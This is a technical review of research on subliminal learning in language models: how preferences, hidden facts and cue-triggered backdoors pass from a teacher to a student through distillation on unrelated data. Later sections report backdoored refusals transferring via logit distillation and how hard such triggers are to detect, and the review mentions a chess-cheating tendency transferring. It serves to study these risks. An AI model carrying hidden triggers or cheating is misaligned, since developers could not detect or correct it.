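Lee's suggestion about deceptive models relies partly on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data that have no visible connection to that trait. Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After training on those lists, a copy of the original model began to name the owl as its favourite animal.

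### The experiment

Other researchers have since repeated the experiment many times, mostly with small open models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The researchers give a model a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation. It might begin "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." The model with this prompt is the teacher.
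2. They ask the teacher to continue thousands of short lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format, and keep about 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tune the student, a copy of the same model without the cat prompt, on the remaining requests and answers.
5. They ask the student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each, and count the answers that name the cat.

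The original model's answers to the same questions provide a baseline. Many studies also train a control student on numbers from a teacher that was not given the special prompt, to check whether training on numbers alone changes the model's preferences.

Questions that ask for a one-word answer can understate how much of a trait the student has picked up. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that many students named "Qwen", the name of the model, as their favourite animal, but mentioned the teacher's favourite animal when answering everyday questions.

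The numbers look random, but they do contain information about the prompt. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show why. Let $s^*$ be the teacher's prompt and $p_s$ the original model's output distribution under some other prompt $s$. The model's average loss on the teacher's numbers is then

$$L(s) = \text{constant} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{s^*}\,\|\,p_s)$$

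The divergence is zero when $s = s^*$, so on average no prompt fits the numbers better than the one that produced them. Hu and colleagues' method searches for a prompt that fits the numbers well, and it identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The loss on held-out numbers averaged 0.516 with Qwen's default prompt, 0.437 with the recovered prompts and 0.410 with the teacher's own prompt.

Subliminal learning doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the filtered numbers still carry information about the preference. But the inequality doesn't explain why ordinary training on the numbers makes the student prefer cats.

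### Why a shared starting point matters

Suppose the student has weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher has weights $\theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the direction of the teacher's change and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Let $f(\theta)$ be the model's outputs on the training inputs, and let $J$ be the matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each weight on each output. Then

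$$f(\theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta) - f(\theta_0) \approx \varepsilon J\Delta$$

The student trains to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With learning rate $\eta$, its first step is

$$\eta J^\top(\varepsilon J\Delta) = \eta\varepsilon J^\top J\Delta$$

and the product of this step with the teacher's change is

$$\eta\varepsilon\,\Delta^\top J^\top J\Delta = \eta\varepsilon\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

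Under this approximation, the student's first step never points away from the teacher's change. The dot product of the two is zero only if the teacher's change has no first-order effect on the training outputs. The derivation doesn't depend on what the inputs are about, so number lists can work as well as questions about cats.

The guarantee disappears if the student starts from different weights, $\theta_1$. Its first step is then approximately

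$$\eta J_1^\top\big(\varepsilon J\Delta + f(\theta_0) - f(\theta_1)\big)$$

where $J_1$ is the student's own matrix. The difference $f(\theta_0) - f(\theta_1)$ has nothing to do with the trait and is usually much larger than the teacher's small change. The product with $\Delta$ can now be positive or negative.

Even with a shared start, moving towards the teacher's weights doesn't guarantee that the student acquires the teacher's trait. Consider a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, whose output on number prompts is $2a + b$. The student starts at (0, 0), the teacher is at (0.1, 0.1), and the learning rate is 0.1. The last two rows are two traits that the teacher might have on other inputs:

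| | Teacher | Student after one step | Student after many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (a, b) | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.06, 0.03) | (0.12, 0.06) |
| Output on numbers, 2a + b | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| First trait, b | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Second trait, 3b − 2a | 0.1 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

The student ends up matching the teacher perfectly on numbers. It acquires part of the first trait but moves in the opposite direction on the second.

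The derivation's guarantee also does not extend to later training steps, because in a nonlinear network $J$ changes as the weights change. Common optimisers such as Adam scale the step for each weight separately, which can break the guarantee even for the first step. In the standard experiment, the teacher and the student start with identical weights and differ only in their prompts, so the derivation applies only if the prompt acts like a small change to the model.

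A toy version of the experiment fits the derivation better. Feng and colleagues, following Cloud and colleagues, used a small network with ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare outputs. The teacher learned to classify handwritten digits. The student started from the same random weights and trained only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It learned to classify digits without ever seeing one. (A student with independently drawn fresh weights would not have this advantage.)

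### Which numbers carry the trait

Zur and colleagues suggested in 2025 that subliminal learning comes from entangled tokens. A language model scores each token by comparing its internal state with a vector for that token. The model has far more tokens than its internal state has dimensions, so some unrelated tokens have similar vectors. A change in the internal state that raises the score for "owl" might therefore also raise the score for "087". A teacher model that favors owls would then write "087" more often, and a student that learns to write "087" would also become more likely to write "owl".

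*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) supports part of this account. In one test, the trait was a preference for the word "seven", and the experimenters left that token out of the training loss. The scores of other tokens tended to rise more the more similar their vectors were to the vector for "seven". The correlation was 0.44, so similarity accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings.

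But Schrodi and colleagues found that a preference could still pass to the student after they removed the entangled tokens from the data. The idea of entanglement is also imprecise. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) distinguishes four possible links between an animal and a number: the two may vary together in the outputs, they may have similar output vectors, the animal may be readable from an internal state, or that state may control the answer. Evidence for one link doesn't establish the others.

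Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the effect to divergence tokens, which occur at the few positions in a list where a cat-loving teacher and an owl-loving teacher would write different digits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that leaving these tokens out of the loss removes most of the transfer. This is strong evidence about where the information is, but it doesn't explain how a few unusual digits make a student like cats.

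### What the student learns from them

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how the cat prompt changes the teacher's activations on average, and called this change the teacher's vector. They then measured how training changed the student's activations on average under a neutral prompt. The student's change became closely aligned with the teacher's vector during training, while a control student's change stayed almost unrelated to it.

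They also removed the vector from the prompted teacher while it wrote numbers, and those numbers transmitted almost none of the preference. When they added the vector to a teacher without the cat prompt, its numbers did transmit the preference. In the trained student, resetting the activations along the student's vector to their original values removed more than half of the effect. These results help close the gap in the derivation, because a prompt that acts like a small added vector can take the place of $\varepsilon\Delta$.

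The account also predicts which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, Blank and colleagues found that a preference transferred more readily if the corresponding vector could steer the original model towards the animal (a correlation of 0.75). Steering failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and so did subliminal learning. But Feng and colleagues later transferred strong preferences for rabbits and frogs in the same Qwen model by changing the training settings, so a failure to steer doesn't mean a preference can't transfer. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports a simpler predictor, the strength of the teacher's own preference. Across 102 small teachers that preferred dogs, its correlation with transfer was 0.86, compared with 0.80 for steerability.

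In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) investigated why a love of cats would affect number lists. The link might be meaningful, for example if the model writes more nines because of the saying that cats have nine lives, or it might be an accident of the weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken a meaningful link, but the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama.

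This is good evidence that accidental structure can carry a preference. That would also explain why teacher and student usually need to start from the same model, since two separately trained models are unlikely to share the same accidental structure. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that the result doesn't show accidental structure is the only cause. Noise might also make a model's number lists more sensitive to any change in its prompt.

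*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that when teachers preferred different colours, the students' preferences formed clusters. A teacher sometimes raised its student's preference for a related colour more than for the colour the teacher itself preferred. Some relationships among traits therefore seem to carry over when students train on the teachers' numbers, even though, on the account above, similar preferences needn't produce similar numbers.

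Hadley and Gultepe also disagree with Blank and colleagues about steering vectors. They found that students of steered teachers learned to imitate the steering vector, but students of prompted teachers did not. The results may conflict partly because the groups used different vectors. Hadley and Gultepe compared the students with a vector taken from the request "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues took theirs from the effect of the cat prompt itself, and a student could match one but not the other. However, Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers, which is harder to reconcile with the steering account. The groups mostly used different models, so the account may hold better for some models than others.

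### Why it takes so much data

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, studied a simplified case in which they knew exactly what the student should learn. They added a known vector $\Delta$ to the teacher's activations and trained only a corresponding vector in the student, leaving all the weights fixed. For the loss functions that language models normally use, the first step points approximately along $F\Delta$, where

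$$F = \text{average of } J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J$$

and $p$ holds the original model's probabilities for the next token. Here $J$ gives the effect of the added vector on the logits. The matrix $F$ plays the same role as $J^\top J$ in the earlier derivation, and the product of $F\Delta$ with $\Delta$ can't be negative either. But $F$ enlarges the parts of $\Delta$ that strongly affect the numbers and shrinks the others. The first step can therefore point in a direction quite different from $\Delta$.

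Further steps gradually correct this distortion. If $\lambda$ measures how strongly one part of $\Delta$ affects the number predictions, the share of that part recovered after $k$ steps is

$$1-(1-\eta\lambda)^k$$

For example, with $\eta\lambda = 0.5$, the student recovers 99.9% after ten steps. With $\eta\lambda = 0.001$, it recovers 1% after ten steps and 99.3% after 5,000.

When the student trained on the teacher's full probabilities, Chen and colleagues recovered the vector almost perfectly from a few hundred number lists. Recovery fell well short when the student trained on the sampled digits, even with tens of thousands of lists. A sampled digit is only noisy evidence of the teacher's probabilities, and the long training needed to recover the weaker parts of $\Delta$ also amplifies the noise. By their formula, a part whose $\lambda$ is a hundredth as large needs a hundred times as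 much independent data to reach the same accuracy.

Repeating the same lists doesn't average out this noise, which fits a result from Feng and colleagues. Students with many trainable parameters acquired less of the preference from 40 passes through 10,000 lists than similar students did from two passes through 25,800 different lists.

### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

Most of these experiments used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small addition to it:

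$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the addition can use, and $\alpha$ sets its scale. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of this method. They trained Qwen students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's default system prompt. Before training, the model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. The table gives the share afterwards, depending on the rank and on the system prompt during testing:

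| System prompt during testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default, as in training | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| Empty | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 16.8% | 15.5% |

The effect was strongest at a middle LoRA rank and mostly vanished when the system prompt changed. It disappeared with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. Switching on the LoRA additions only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt reproduced most of the effect for cats and eagles. The student had apparently tied its new preference to a word that appeared in every training example.

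These results show that the effect depends on context, but it can be strong. When Nief and colleagues used the ChatGPT prompt in both training and testing, the rank-8 student named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers. A developer who tests a student under a different system prompt from the one used in training could easily miss a preference this strong.

A more serious problem with the argument about rank is that Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher rate. Feng and colleagues reproduced the peak at a middle rank with a shared learning rate, then found that it disappeared when they tuned the rate separately for each rank. With 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student at rank 1 named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the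 preference strongly, though transferring a preference for dogs took a million.

LoRA makes subliminal learning much easier but isn't necessary for it. Feng and colleagues think it helps because it restricts the student to simple changes, and learning a general liking for cats is a simpler change than memorising thousands of lists. In support, they trained students at rank 256 on 10,000 lists. The students hardly acquired the preference unless training penalised the size of the LoRA weights, in which case they named the cat in more than 70% of their answers.

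Their figures may overstate what happens in ordinary use, because they chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer. A developer would more likely choose the one with the lowest loss on held-out data. When Feng and colleagues chose the rate that way, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred at low ranks, but preferences for owls and dogs transferred little at any rank.

Cloud and colleagues found strong, consistent transfer with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. These results fit Nief and colleagues' account if the service uses LoRA and contradict it if the service uses full fine-tuning, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service trains models. Either way, the results show that the effect isn't confined to small open models or to settings that researchers chose to produce it.

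A student's failure to acquire a trait is also poor evidence that its training data were free of it. Hu and colleagues recovered prompts naming the teacher's favorite animal from number lists that had produced no subliminal learning. When they added meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, or trained only the vectors that represent its input tokens, some models that had shown no effect began to acquire the preference.

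### Transfer between different models

The derivation gives no reason to expect transfer between models with different starting weights, and any such transfer through number lists is weak. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named it in only a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

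Draganov and colleagues reported much stronger evidence of transfer between model families when the teacher answered a broad range of ordinary requests. In their version, called phantom transfer, a system prompt gives the teacher a favourable view of a subject such as Catholicism. Filters then remove answers that refer to the subject, and another language model checks for subtler signs.

Ordinary text can hint at a preference in many more ways than a list of numbers can. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment" in about one in 200 of the supposedly clean answers. A different checking model rejected about half of a sample of the answers containing such words, compared with 2% of the others. The researchers then had the teacher write new answers and filtered them with this stricter checker. At rank 1, students trained on the new answers named Catholicism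 about half as often, although the comparison used only one run.

Much of the transfer between different models may therefore be ordinary learning from faint clues that any model could learn from. This doesn't require shared weights, so starting from a different model doesn't prevent transfer if the text still contains such clues. It is also compatible with the evidence that number lists transmit traits mainly through structure specific to one model.

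### New traits and existing ones

The student could already express a preference for cats. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the teacher's prompt made the original model name the chosen animal 98% of the time with no change to its weights. Subliminal learning made the preference appear without the prompt, which is a case of reweighting.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found similar reweighting for a more worrying trait, a tendency to cheat. They steered a Qwen model to cheat at computer chess and trained student models on lists of numbers it generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

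Training on unrelated data also strengthened an existing ability, counting letters in a string of words. The original model was right 27.3% of the time. A student trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated requests reached 44.1%. Training only the attention layers (the parts that combine information from different tokens) in both teacher and student raised the student's score to 59.8%. A control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%, so the improvement came from the teacher's skill.

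To test whether a teacher can pass on an ability that no model could have learned in pretraining, Dubiński and colleagues used a small neural network with random weights, which turns four whole numbers into four others by an arbitrary rule. The teacher learned the rule from 50,000 examples, then continued lists of words and answered ordinary requests. The experimenters removed every text that contained digits or words from the task and trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for the remaining texts.

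The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. The best linear formula fitted directly to the teacher's examples explained 27%. The original model produced an answer in the right format only 3 times in 3,000. Two other random networks gave similar but weaker results.

Distillation added something here, as it did with Tang and Yang's random tables. The result also suggests a limit to the steering-vector account. A single vector trained directly on the task did about as well as the student on ordinary inputs, but much worse on inputs halfway between whole numbers, where it explained 11% of the variation, compared with 29% for the student.

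The new ability was much harder to transfer than a preference. A student trained on the teacher's sampled words instead of its probabilities learned to answer with four numbers, but its answers explained none of the variation. Transfer can also fail when the teacher and student don't share a base model. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on answers from a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters, the student scored 9.5% on the task, against 9.3% for its control. Direct training on letter counting raised the same model to 80.9%, so it could learn the task.

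## Which filtered facts and triggered behaviours reach the student

Subliminal learning works best when teacher and student start from the same weights. Soft targets can also carry filtered information to a student that shares no weights with its teacher, as Hinton and colleagues found in 2015 with the student that never saw a 3. That student made 206 errors on the 10,000 test digits, 133 of them on the 1,010 images of 3s, so it recognised 87% of the 3s before anyone adjusted it. After the correction to its bias for that class, it made 109 errors, only 14 of them on 3s. (The correction made it slightly worse on the other digits, where its errors rose from 73 to 95.)

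In a more extreme version, the student trained only on images of 7s and 8s. It got 47.3% of the test digits wrong, or 13.2% after the experimenters lowered its biases for those two classes. A student that could recognise only 7s and 8s would have got about 80% wrong. The actual student learned about the other eight digits from the small probabilities that the teacher assigned to those digits on images of 7s and 8s.

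Deleting every document about a forbidden subject is much like deleting every image of the digit 3. The filter checks the text, but in logit distillation the student learns from the teacher's probabilities.

### A harmless sentence that reveals a filtered fact

Foote gave an example of the same problem in language. A company has data centres at two sites, y and z, and the developer doesn't want the student to learn about y. The developer deletes every sentence that mentions y but keeps a harmless one, which says that the company has a data centre in z. The teacher knows about both sites. When it reaches the name of the site, its probabilities might look like this:

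| Next word | Text alone | Teacher's probabilities | Probabilities with y deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| y | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

A student that trains on the text alone learns only about z. With logit distillation, the student learns to name y 45% of the time, even though the sentence it trains on never mentions y.

Sequence distillation is safer in this example. If the teacher generates the sentence itself, about 45% of its samples name y, but the filter deletes those, so the student doesn't train on them.

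With logit distillation, the developer can also delete y from the teacher's probabilities and rescale the rest, as in the last column. This stops the leak at that word, but the developer has to know every word that could reveal the site, such as a street name or the name of a nearby town. Deletion may also fail when teacher and student share starting weights. Dubiński and colleagues deleted digits and task-related words from the teacher's probabilities in their experiment with the random neural network, but the student still learned part of the rule.

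Foote and colleagues tried filtering in two settings and described the results informally, without figures. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the student still did well on the unwanted material after they removed it from the distillation data. Filtering worked better in the English and Korean setting that Lee and colleagues used for unlearning.

Foote's explanation is that the wanted and unwanted material appeared in similar contexts in the stories but in very different ones in the two languages. If the unwanted subject is trees, for example, a story without any trees may still contain the words "The cat climbed up the", and the teacher will give "tree" a high probability as the next word. An English sentence rarely makes a Korean word likely. This is plausible, but two preliminary experiments can't establish it. Hazardous biology probably resembles the stories more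 than the languages, because it shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary biology. This is a reason to suppress a capability in the teacher before distillation rather than rely on filtering the text.

A student can learn a whole ability from its teacher without seeing any examples of its use. *Short Data, Long Context*, a 2026 paper on how models represent word positions, examines students that can handle long documents although they trained only on short ones. Their teachers could handle long documents, and the paper traces how the teacher's handling of positions affects the probabilities the student learns from.

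### Facts that a teacher has memorised

The harmless sentence about z has an obvious place for y to appear. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested whether facts can leak when nothing connects them. They trained GPT-2, a small and by now old language model, to memorise 6,000 random items. Each item paired three random numbers with one of 1,000 random labels. Students with the same architecture then trained on the teacher's probabilities for some of the items, and the experimenters tested them on the rest:

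| Share of items the student saw | Correct on the unseen items |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

A random guess would be right 0.1% of the time. The students can't have worked out the missing labels from a rule, because there was none. The teacher stores all the items in the same weights, so its probabilities for one item depend slightly on the others.

A teacher that is a two-class linear classifier with 1,000 input features can memorise up to about 2,000 random labels. By Phuong and Lampert's theorem, a student can recover all of the teacher's weights from 1,000 examples if it sees the teacher's exact scores. If the teacher has memorised 1,500 labels and the student trains on the teacher's scores for 1,200 of those examples, the student recovers the teacher exactly, so it also gets the other 300 right.

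Behrens and Zdeborová chose conditions that favour leakage, including a temperature of 20 for GPT-2. Both GPT-2 models were also pretrained, so a shared starting point may have contributed to the leakage. In a separate arithmetic experiment, a temperature of 0.1 made the student's performance independent of what its teacher had memorised.

They also compared two ways of hiding a class from a small network. When they removed the class's examples from the training data, the student could still recognise some of them, much like the missing 3s. The student did far worse on the class when they deleted it from the teacher's probabilities for all other examples. This supports filtering the probabilities as well as the text, at least where the developer can list the answers to delete.

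Much less passes to the student when the test is whether it can recite a passage. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web passages, then used logit distillation to train a 1.4-billion-parameter student on the same passages. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given 50 tokens of it, reproduced the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that an ordinary model of the student's size had not. The student memorised only 18 of these, even though all of them were in its training data.

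This is reassuring about copyrighted text or private documents, but it doesn't contradict the GPT-2 result. Reciting a passage requires 50 correct tokens in a row. A student with an independent 95% chance of getting each token right would recite only about 8% of such passages. But one correct token could be enough to reveal the location of a data centre that a developer wants to hide.

In Borkar and colleagues' experiments, sequence distillation passed on about 2.7 times as many of the teacher's own memorised passages as logit distillation did, probably because the text the teacher generated sometimes contained those passages word for word. However, logit distillation is more likely to pass on facts that the text leaves out.

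### Two hidden properties and four kinds of distillation

In October 2026, Mansurov and colleagues compared how well two hidden properties survive distillation. They trained some teachers on the questions and answers of a multiple-choice benchmark. They trained others to refuse any request that contained a particular cue and to answer normally without it, a triggered behaviour known as a backdoor.

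Each teacher then produced two sets of 3,000 examples, one of number lists and one of answers to ordinary questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions. Students trained on either the teacher's text or its probabilities for that text, which made four kinds of distillation. Neither set contained benchmark questions or examples of the triggered refusals.

The Qwen teacher had 1.7 billion parameters, and its students were a copy of the original model and a smaller one with 0.6 billion. The Gemma teacher also had a student of its own size and a smaller one. GPQA consists of very difficult science questions and ARC-Challenge of school science questions. The table gives accuracy on both, and the share of requests refused when the cue was present:

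| Test | Student | Before | Numbers, text | Numbers, probabilities | Dolly, text | Dolly, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 24.2% | 27.3% | 26.3% | 27.3% | 29.8% |
| GPQA | Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3% | 29.8% | 29.3% | 31.3% | 29.8% |
| GPQA | Gemma-4B | 29.3% | 31.3% | 28.8% | 35.9% | 35.9% |
| GPQA | Gemma-2B | 25.3% | 29.3% | 28.3% | 29.8% | 28.8% |
| ARC | Qwen3-1.7B | 73.7% | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.0% | 78.2% |
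| ARC | Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 56.3% | 55.5% | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| ARC | Gemma-4B | 89.4% | 89.3% | 88.9% | 90.2% | 89.3% |
| ARC | Gemma-2B | 77.8% | 78.0% | 77.7% | 78.2% | 76.9% |
| Refusals | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 0.5% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Refusals | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Refusals | Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Refusals | Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

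Mansurov and colleagues conclude that benchmark knowledge reaches the student through all four kinds of distillation, but that the backdoor reaches it to a substantial degree only through the teacher's probabilities. The evidence is much stronger for the conclusion about the backdoor than for the one about benchmarks.

### How strong the benchmark evidence is

The GPQA scores come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of only 198 questions. A score near 27% has a standard error of about 3 points, so a typical gain of 3 points, or six questions, could easily be chance. Three of the four students started at about 25%, which is what guessing would give. Even the largest gain, 13 questions, is only about 1.4 standard errors of the difference if we treat the two scores as independent.

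Fifteen of the 16 GPQA results are higher than the student's original score. This is weaker evidence than it appears because the four results for each student share one baseline. If a student scored low by chance on its first test, all four of its distilled versions would appear to have improved.

A control on the smallest Qwen model helps to separate the teacher's benchmark training from the effects of distillation in general. Mansurov and colleagues repeated all four kinds of distillation with a clean teacher, which had no benchmark training:

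| Distillation data | GPQA, clean teacher | GPQA, benchmark teacher | ARC, clean teacher | ARC, benchmark teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, text | 28.3% | 29.8% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| Numbers, probabilities | 28.3% | 29.3% | 52.0% | 55.5% |
| Dolly, text | 26.3% | 31.3% | 49.2% | 57.3% |
| Dolly, probabilities | 25.8% | 29.8% | 49.0% | 56.7% |

With number lists, the benchmark teacher's students got only two or three more GPQA questions right than the clean teacher's. With Dolly, the difference was eight to ten questions, which is suggestive. On ARC-Challenge, the difference was between 3.5 and 8.9 points. That test has nearly 1,200 questions and a standard error of about 1.5 points at this level, so most of these differences are unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen.

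Results can also vary by chance, and most come from a single random seed. The clean teacher's students ranged from 47.4% to 52.0% on ARC-Challenge, although none had learned anything about that benchmark from their teacher. Only more runs could show how much of the remaining difference would persist.

The Gemma students hardly changed on ARC-Challenge. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that the larger one had little room to improve. But its teacher may also have had little to pass on, because benchmark training had slightly lowered the teacher's score, from 89.4% to 88.6%. The Qwen teacher's score had risen from 73.7% to 80.6%, and the student of the same size recovered 42% to 64% of that gain.

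The two benchmarks also test different claims. The GPQA teacher trained on the test questions themselves, so a student's gain there would mean that test answers had leaked. For ARC-Challenge, the training and test questions were separate, so a gain means that the student became better at such questions in general. The convincing results therefore show a general improvement in one family of models. This study has only weak evidence that answers to specific test questions leaked, though *Data Laundering* (2024), an earlier paper with the same lead author, reports that benchmark knowledge can pass to small students even through artificial, meaningless text.

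### Refusals that depend on a cue

When trained on text alone, the students refused an average of 1.1% of requests that contained the cue, whether the text was number lists or Dolly answers, compared with 0.75% for the original models. When trained on the teacher's probabilities (logit distillation), they refused an average of 5.0% with number lists and 57.5% with Dolly. These differences are far too large to be sampling error, and all four students refused much more often after logit distillation on Dolly.

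The 57.5% is for the cue that transferred best of the four Mansurov and colleagues tried. The average across all four was 31.0% for logit distillation on Dolly and 1.7% for sequence distillation, slightly lower than the original models' 2.2%.

Students that started from the same weights as their teacher refused more often than the smaller students, 77% against 38% on average with the strongest cue. This fits the earlier argument about shared starting weights, though the difference in size could also explain it. The smaller students still picked up much of the behaviour, so starting from a different model doesn't reliably prevent logit distillation from passing it on.

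Sequence distillation may have left a trace that the refusal rate doesn't capture. On prompts with a cue, the original Gemma-4B gave the tokens of the teacher's refusal sentence a geometric mean probability of about 4%. After training on the teacher's Dolly answers, the average rose to about 25%, although the model almost never refused. After logit distillation, the average was 56%. The increase from text alone may only reflect a general change in style, but if it is a response to the cue, the refusal is still latent in the student.

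### Broad changes and conditional ones

Mansurov and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much of the teacher's output each property affects. Benchmark training changes the teacher broadly, slightly altering its answers to many unrelated prompts. A backdoor should alter its answers only when the cue appears. If the distillation prompts don't contain the cue, the teacher's text is almost the same as a clean teacher's, so the student has very little from which to learn the backdoor.

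In practice, training a backdoor into the teacher also slightly changes its outputs on other prompts, and these changes are far easier to detect in its probabilities than in its text. Suppose the backdoor raises the probability of some word from 1% to 1.2% on a harmless prompt. The teacher's probabilities show this difference directly, but a student trained only on words sampled from the teacher would need about 10,000 samples from that prompt before the difference reached two standard errors.

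The similarity of contexts probably matters here, as it did for filtering. A refusal is a possible answer to any Dolly question, so the teacher has to give refusals some probability there, whereas a number list would hardly continue with a refusal. This would explain why the same method transferred so much more of the backdoor through Dolly than through number lists.

The explanation fits the results, but the refusal rates don't test it directly. Researchers could do so by measuring how far each teacher's probabilities had moved on the distillation prompts and checking whether that predicts how much the student learns.

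Dubiński and colleagues, also in October 2026, found that a backdoor can pass through number lists after all. Their teacher changed the language of its answers when a prompt contained a certain kind of name. The student trained on the teacher's probabilities for number lists that contained no names or foreign words. It then changed language on 23.5% of prompts with such a name and 0.0% of those without one. It also changed language on 20.2% of prompts with names that had not appeared in the teacher's training, so it had learned something more general than a list of words.

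They also report some transfer from text alone, using 4.5 million number lists and a teacher they had altered with a steering vector. Mansurov and colleagues used 3,000 lists, so their near-zero results for sequence distillation hold for small datasets and may not hold for the much larger ones that companies use.

### Testing a student for a triggered behaviour

Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a triggered behaviour. The Gemma-4B student refused 85.5% of requests with the cue but only 4% of the same requests without it. Inspecting the distillation data wouldn't have revealed the behaviour either, since no example showed it.

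If the tester knows the cue, the main difficulty is recognising the behaviour. Mansurov and colleagues first searched the students' answers for the fixed refusal sentence that the teachers had learned, but didn't find it in any of them, whatever the kind of distillation. The students refused in different words, so the reported rates are based on another language model's judgment of whether each answer was a refusal. Its judgments agreed with human ones in 98% of a sample of 50. Some answers gave the cue itself as the problem, for example that it wasn't valid in a database query, and a reader could easily mistake this for a sensible check of the input.

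An unknown cue is much harder to find. Suppose it is one of 100,000 possible words, and the student responds to it only 19% of the time, as the smaller Qwen student did. The tester would need about 15 prompts per word for a 95% chance of seeing a response, or 1.5 million prompts. If the cue is a pair of words, the total rises to 150 billion. Testing the teacher is easier because it responded to its cue at least 98.5% of the time, so one prompt per word would usually be enough. Even then, searching through pairs would take 10 billion prompts.

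A tester can measure a broad property such as benchmark knowledge without a cue, but needs a good comparison. The best one is a student distilled from a clean teacher on the same prompts, with several training runs of each student. Detecting a 3-point gain at two standard errors, when scores are near 27%, would take about 1,750 questions if the two scores are independent. GPQA Diamond has about a ninth as many.
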